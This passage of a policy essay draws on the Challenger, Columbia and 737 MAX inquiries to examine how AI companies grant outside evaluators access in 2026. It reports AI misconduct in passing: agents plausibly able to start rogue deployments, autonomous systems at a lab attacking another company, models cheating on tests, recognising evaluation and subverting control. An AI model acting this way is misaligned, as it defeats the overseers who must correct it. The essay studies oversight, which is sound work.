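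The most important conclusions in AI evaluation are harder to check by repeating the work. A second team could have reproduced every attempt in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and still reached a very different time horizon by counting the cheating differently. When an evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer, no measurement can quickly show that the evaluator was wrong, and a year without incident could mean the judgement was right or merely lucky. An accuracy bonus would have to ignore such judgements, and might lead evaluators to put less effort into them and more into whatever back-checkers can score.

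The other parts of the Gujarat system would also need adapting. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. Randomly assigning one of three evaluators who all hope to work with the same few companies would remove much less of the pressure to please those companies. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat also cleaned up because they expected the board to read the reports and act on them.

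## Accident inquiries into safety review by insiders

Field studies like the Gujarat trial compare many inspectors, but they rarely follow one warning from the person who raised it to the person who could act on it. Accident inquiries can do this, because investigators can demand documents and question everyone involved. Three especially useful American inquiries cover the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. In all three cases, insiders had raised concerns beforehand.

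### Challenger and the night before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand rocket booster, where hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, testified that they had been discussing problems with the O-rings for years, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

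NASA approved launches through four levels of review. Contractors certified their own parts at the lowest level. Above them were project managers such as Marshall's Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and his boss Stanley Reinartz. They answered to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, who answered to NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened on 27 January, after forecasters predicted a night well below freezing (times are Eastern):

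- **2:30 pm.** Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the forecast and met to discuss the O-rings.
- **5:45 pm.** They raised their concerns in a first call with Marshall. Reinartz's deputy understood them to be asking for a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions, and did not alert him.
- **8:45 pm.** In a second call, the engineers argued that cold O-rings harden and seal more slowly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.
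- **10:30 pm.** Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thiokol's most senior manager there, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers.
- **11 pm.** Thiokol's managers rejoined the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.
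- **11:30 pm.** Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings.

Aldrich, Moore and the launch director could have stopped the launch, but none of them knew that Thiokol had objected. They also didn't know that Marshall had put a formal restriction on launches in 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row.

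In the simple model, the detection rate was high, but the reporting rate depended on several people each passing warnings on. If Thiokol's managers, and then Mulloy, Reinartz and Aldrich, had each passed on 80% (an invented figure) of the serious warnings they received, Moore would have heard 41% of them.

### Pressure or gradual acceptance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt it had to prove the motor would fail, which it could not do.

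Switching the burden of proof can by itself decide whether a launch goes ahead. If the evidence leaves a one in ten chance of disaster, a rule that requires proof of safety stops the launch, while a rule that requires proof of danger allows it. Boisjoly's evidence was too weak to prove that the launch was unsafe. The worst leak of soot past a seal had occurred on the coldest flight, but a smaller one had occurred at 75°F, and he had no data to quantify the risk.

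The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which is discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers saw damaged O-rings on flight after flight, and each time they analysed the damage and found a reason to tolerate it. Damage that would once have alarmed them came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". On this account, the managers were not knowingly risking lives to keep a schedule.

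Some of the testimony to the commission fits this well. Aldrich found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to his office. Even Boisjoly had what he called a "comfort basis" for flying with the joint in warmer weather.

I think both explanations are partly right. Gradual acceptance explains why NASA was still flying with that joint in 1986, and pressure better explains why Thiokol's managers changed their advice within half an hour. But the two problems need different remedies. Protecting engineers from an important customer doesn't help if the engineers themselves have come to see the damage as normal. That requires a reviewer who wasn't there for the earlier flights, or a limit that the team writes down in advance and cannot waive on its own. Insider knowledge made a real danger look familiar at NASA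 and Thiokol, and an AI evaluation team that has watched ten models cheat on its tests could similarly stop reporting cheating as a finding.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and its seven crew members died.

Unlike the O-ring dispute, the foam strike was no secret. A photographic team confirmed it from launch film and emailed a report and video clips around NASA and its contractors. But nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images, and the investigators counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the official account published by Spaceflight Now.

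The requests failed partly because they did not come through the official channel. Managers asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, could not find anyone, and dropped the matter. The engineers could not prove they needed pictures without knowing how bad the damage was, which only pictures could show. As at Thiokol, they had to show the situation was unsafe before anyone would act. Foam had also hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to think of foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

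The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find that NASA had rebuilt its safety organisation after Challenger, but found the attitudes and decisions of shuttle managers and engineers "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

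The separation matters because a waiver usually saves time or money. Before Challenger, Mulloy imposed the restriction on launches and also waived it, while he was responsible for delivering boosters on time. Under the board's proposal, the decision would have gone to a NASA engineer who understood the shuttle but lost nothing by a delay. The proposal thus aimed to add organisational independence without giving up insider knowledge. It would do less to prevent gradual acceptance, since the new authority would see the same harmless foam strikes as everyone else.

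The shuttle's later record cannot show whether the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and then flew 22 more without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of no further loss would still have been about two in three.

### The 737 MAX and Boeing's own certifiers

For more than 50 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives. They checked designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, work for the nuclear regulator.

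The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for some caution about its harshest judgements, but much of the report is based on Boeing's own emails and test records.

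Between 2005 and 2009, the FAA replaced a system of delegation in which each representative dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives itself, and its managers and advisers handled most communication with the regulator. The FAA's Boeing office had around 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

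Boeing surveyed its representatives that same month. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House staff describe the 39% inconsistently, in one place as having experienced undue pressure and in another as having perceived potential undue pressure. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme knew about the survey and told the committee's staff that undue pressure was not a significant issue.

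The representatives had found some of the most important problems, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

| Year | What a representative knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | Adopted the plan, with the representative's agreement |
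| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Kept the single sensor |
| 2015–2018 | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic" | Kept the result inside the company, though federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within 4 seconds |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled with it | Made minor adjustments |
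| 2017 | An alert for disagreement between sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Went on delivering them |

FAA rules did not specifically require representatives to pass on concerns like these. The concerns about the single sensor and the repeated activation later proved central to both crashes. The insiders had identified important problems, as people hope insiders will, but had not told anyone outside the company. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, also found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, according to Claims Journal (2020).

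The FAA also made mistakes. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the aircraft's tail more strongly at low speed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did. In a second report, the inspector general found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as described in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

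FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA staff survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to. Still, sending every concern to the FAA would not have been enough if its managers then sided with the company.

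### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have certified the 737 MAX alone. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for each engineer in the FAA's Boeing office, and aircraft have become so complex that the people who know a component best usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work for the same reason. The American system was meant to let manufacturers handle familiar, low-risk items so that the regulator could concentrate on new and critical ones.

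Defenders could also cite the safety record of American airlines, which had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The FAA's acting head repeated the point in May 2019, after both crashes. The figure excludes those crashes because both airlines were foreign, and it mostly reflects aircraft designed before the new system took full effect. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the FAA had to ground two models developed under that system, the 787 and the 737 MAX, but does not blame delegation for all their faults.

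The inquiry's main finding was that the FAA delegated the wrong work. The FAA first kept the review of the safety documents for MCAS and then delegated it to Boeing, even though MCAS was new and could override other flight controls. An international panel commissioned by the FAA concluded that FAA technical staff would probably have spotted this danger if they had known the details. The panel recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas and open communication between company representatives and FAA engineers. Neither proposal requires the regulator to do everything itself. An AI regulator with a small staff could likewise leave routine tests to a company's internal team, but it would need to decide for itself which tests not to delegate and hear from that team directly.

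### What has changed since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which broadly reformed aircraft certification (Aviacionaldia, 2025). The Act requires the FAA to approve each representative individually and to provide advisers whom representatives can contact. It also bans managers from interfering with representatives' work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. These provisions directly address the failures in the table.

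Changing practice has taken longer. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. That October, the inspector general judged the FAA's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems and allegations of undue pressure "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit (2024) made 16 recommendations.

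The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks doing the final checks. In July 2026, the FAA returned all of this work to Boeing because both sets of inspectors were reporting similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA calls the Boeing unit that does this work "an independent group within the company" and plans to have its own inspectors work earlier in production.

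Comparing insiders with outsiders before trusting the insiders again was a good idea, and AI regulators could copy it. But the two groups checked different aircraft, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was watching, and may be less strict now that the comparison is over. Most importantly, these checks establish only whether Boeing has built each aircraft properly, so they would not have caught MCAS, which was a fault in the design.

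### The limits of accident inquiries

Hardy told the Challenger commission that the argument over the O-rings was much like those before many earlier launches, and Mulloy said that project managers settled many problems without telling Aldrich or Moore. If they were right, many similar disputes ended in safe flights, and no commission studied them. We cannot tell from Challenger whether NASA's managers were wrong half the time they overruled engineers or one time in a hundred. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, acknowledged a similar imbalance when he said that a report on all the good things NASA does would have been thicker than his own, as quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

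Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The charts Boisjoly presented the night before the launch showed a loose pattern with an exception at 75°F. Officials may overestimate how they would have reacted. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But he learned on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and he did not pass this on.

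Witnesses disagree even about simple facts. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that he argued for a delay while his colleagues in Utah talked privately. Mulloy and Hardy remembered him making a point in favour of launching just before that discussion began. Everyone involved had strong reasons to remember the evening in a way that reflected well on them.

*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* also includes the board's warning that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process. A dramatic event, such as a late-night phone call, attracts more attention than six routine waivers. Organisations could collect less dramatic evidence by recording every safety objection, who overruled it and what happened afterwards, including when nothing went wrong.

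## The terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators

The FAA could take final inspections back from Boeing because certification was legally the FAA's job. Outside evaluators of AI companies have mostly had no such legal authority. They see what a company agrees to show them, for as long as it agrees, so the wording of the agreements largely determines what they can find and publish.

### From pre-release tests to company reviews

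Some of METR's early agreements to test a model before release required it to let the company review and approve its reports, which meant the company could keep a bad result from the public. METR was wary of calling this work auditing, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needed.

A test just before release also measures a model at only one point in time. The AI Security Institute suggests testing as well when a model in training outperforms the best earlier model, when a company adds a feature such as web search to a released system, and when outside researchers find a way to get better performance from existing models. Evaluators can test at all of these points only if they have a continuing relationship with the company.

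For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews, in addition to the evidence in the public version.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR tried a similar approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The pilot had three steps:

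1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote one public report about the whole industry.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

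None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. This was a real improvement on the earlier agreements, but METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the pilot:

- A company could leave without any announcement, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
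- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR had a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.
- METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

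The last admission is less serious than it sounds, since any careful editor cuts weak and irrelevant claims. But METR might have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company. It lists these cuts among the effects of needing the companies' goodwill, which suggests that it treated unflattering claims somewhat differently from flattering ones. The condition V > p × A predicts this sort of softening, which METR describes in its own work.

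The right to leave silently is a more serious problem. Because companies approved disclosures after METR had written the private reports, a company could have learned what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and the two with the worst monitoring drop out at that stage. The public report would cover only the four with better monitoring, and readers would not know that two had left. All four companies named in METR's pilot stayed in, and METR stands by its conclusions about them. But METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and the problem would grow if more companies took part.

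### The pledges of September 2026

During the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NPR reported that the details shook the field and drew public attention to the risk of catastrophe. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted by Gyges) that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models.

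Amodei called embedding outside evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed to it whether or not its rivals followed. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, also cites calls for embedding from Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

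According to Anthropic's summary, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could plausibly claim to have kept it by giving an outside group a week with each new model before release.

Like bank supervisors, METR's evaluators have a desk and a badge at the company they examine, but METR has no power to order Anthropic to change its practices. Gyges objects that nobody can opt out of legally required oversight, whereas Anthropic can remove an evaluator who doesn't "play nice". Gyges adds that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

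### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR employees internal access. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but according to EconoTimes, it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

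Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In return, METR could disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, and METR said some of them were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. Even without a veto over a report's conclusion, a company with such a broad redaction right can leave readers unable to check it.

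Anthropic's reasons for withholding information have some merit. It says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a full account of how would help rivals do the same. But this reason could justify withholding nearly everything an outsider would want to know about AI's effect on Anthropic's research.

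Anthropic has admitted several evaluators, including METR. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic pays Accenture, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations:

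- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.
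- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says it gives the assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, copies of models saved during training, and discussions with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this account and welcomes the choice of organisations, but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment. That seems right, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

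Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest set of terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier tests and training runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

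Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI can read the report before publication and request redactions of non-public information. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report. As written, these terms give Transluce a better position than METR had in November, when Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

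But Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction may matter more than all the others, because a main reason for placing evaluators inside a company is that a model can do harm there long before release. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its developers, it can tell the board committee but cannot publish the result.

### What OpenAI's employees can tell Apollo

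OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo Research's report, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency".

The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would first check the records for a gap. If the records were inconclusive, it would ask OpenAI to formally attest to the shutdown. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but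 could not publish what the engineer had said.

This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish office gossip as fact. But companies also decline to confirm things for ordinary legal reasons, so a reader who learns that OpenAI refused an attestation cannot tell whether the engineer was wrong or the lawyers were cautious.

Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. This could deter the employees with the most to say. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives feared the consequences of reporting undue pressure even to their own employer. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes dismissals that may make an OpenAI engineer even warier of talking to an outside evaluator.

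### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR. As Von Arx reads it, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

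OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

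OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But the pilots do not give outsiders the employee-level access that Altman promised, and OpenAI's account does not mention his promise. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from this stronger promise but hopes that the pilots are a step towards keeping it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had probably fulfilled the Accord but had not kept Altman's promise.

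The table compares the main arrangements. It describes the November pilots mostly through Transluce's agreement.

| | Early pre-release tests | METR's pilot, February–March 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI's pilots, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Company | METR ran it; companies volunteered | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
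| What the evaluator sees | Mostly a nearly finished model's answers | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Nearly what the company's risk-assessment team sees | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents |
| Who pays | Donors, in METR's case | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
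| Who can veto or redact | Company could veto some reports | No veto; each company could redact its own information | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Who can end it | Company, by not inviting the evaluator back | Any company, silently, until it approved disclosures | Anthropic, according to Gyges | Ends after six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo) |

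### Proposed standards

The field has no settled standard, as OpenAI said, but there are several proposals. The broadest is the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which sets conditions on ownership, pay and retaliation. It also states that embedded evaluators should see the same relevant systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This is more precise than "employee-like", since a junior employee may see very little. Anthropic's terms come close to meeting this standard, while OpenAI's fall well short.

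The letter's other conditions cover what happens to the findings:

- Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- Evaluators should be able to talk to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
- They should have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.
- Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with each other and with employees.

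Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information is broader than the first condition allows. OpenAI meets much of the second condition, since Transluce can take concerns directly to the board committee. However, OpenAI's approved lists and its requirement that it be told about conversations conflict with the third. OpenAI's choice of four organisations is a good start on the last condition.

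The AI Evaluator Forum has also written a more formal set of terms, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The Forum counts METR's spring pilot among the early adoptions of AEF-1, even though companies could leave that pilot silently. An evaluator who cites AEF-1 may therefore not have secured everything in the letter, so readers still need to check the individual terms.

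Some standards apply to the evaluators themselves. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. In its guidance, Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Earlier industry guidance was less demanding. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum treated outside assessment mainly as a way to confirm the internal team's findings, which an evaluator can do without working on site.

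The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, the middle combines grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Pairing access with information makes sense because an evaluator who can inspect a model's activations but doesn't know how the company trained it may misread them. However, the levels describe access to a model, and most of what METR wants to see at Anthropic, such as incident records and monitoring procedures, concerns the company.

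*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy". A developer wants to protect its model, and an evaluator wants to protect its unpublished tests, because a developer that has seen the tests could train the model to pass them. Embedded evaluators have more trouble protecting their tests because they work on the company's premises and often on its devices. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests inside OpenAI, but it may then have to assume that OpenAI has seen them.

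### What the law requires

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first from any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much this improves on a voluntary agreement depends largely on who picks the auditor. If developers can choose, pay and replace their own auditors, Illinois will have copied the old system in Gujarat, where a court also required audits but the auditors left most violations out of their reports.

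Other states mostly require companies to disclose information themselves. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An outside evaluator can compare a company's incident reports with what its staff say, but these laws do not require the company to admit one.

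Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. Signing is voluntary, but the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

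### The case for embedding

Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. When an evaluator arrives just before release, the model may also recognise that it is being tested. Someone inside the company can instead look at what models did during training and internal use, when nobody was testing them.

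Embedded evaluators will still know less than the staff. Apollo Research concedes that developers have more context about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly acquire. But it claims that outsiders have a different advantage, because investigating deceptive models takes skills that product teams don't need, and one group can develop those skills and use them at several companies. This only works if several companies grant access. In late 2026, METR was working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had a chance to notice when something that seemed normal at one company was unusual at the other.

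Apollo also argues that an outsider can read sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, which makes a developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. This part of the case is the most attractive to companies and also the most disputed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, objects that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. An auditor's statement that a company's accounts are in order is useful because accountants broadly agree on what that means. Nobody has a comparable definition of a model that is unlikely to escape control, so an evaluator's verdict is mostly a judgement call.

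Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Rival companies could then learn which safety methods work, and the public could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. METR's Hugging Face report, for example, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Still, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as the report's writers can.

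METR published that report in August 2026, before the embedding agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November it had much closer access to Anthropic, but could publish only a minority of its most informative evidence. The subjects differed, so comparing the two cases is not a fair test of embedding, but it does show that an evaluator can get closer access without the public seeing more evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

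Gyges's other objection is that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes. The strength of this objection depends on how visible the withdrawal would be. If Anthropic expelled METR after an embarrassing report, journalists would notice, and many people would assume the worst. Since September's pledges, that prospect has probably become a fairly strong deterrent. A company can more easily let a short contract run out. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end in January 2027, so Transluce may be finishing its report while negotiating the larger assessment planned for early that year. In the earlier notation, p is then highest when Transluce has to decide how bluntly to write.

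A company could lower p by agreeing to the next assessment before it sees the results of the first. It could also let an evaluator stay but quietly refuse their requests, which outsiders would find much harder to detect than an expulsion. Transluce has the right to publish its refused requests, which addresses this problem directly and has no downside for OpenAI unless it refuses something important.

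## Who works as an evaluator, and who pays

Transluce is charging OpenAI nothing for its six weeks of work, and METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so somebody else has to pay their staff. Who provides that money and where the staff used to work affect how far readers can trust a report, even when the contract behind it is good.

### Where the money comes from

Donations pay for most of METR's work. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees, but it does use "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the units of text that companies use to measure and charge for the use of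 their models.

Gyges objects that METR's free tokens are worth money, and that METR could in principle resell them for many millions of dollars. The resale value overstates the problem, because METR wouldn't resell them and nobody can test a model without running it. But METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to pay for them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them at will. METR could reduce its dependence on providers by buying the tokens it uses for ordinary engineering and accepting free ones only for tests.

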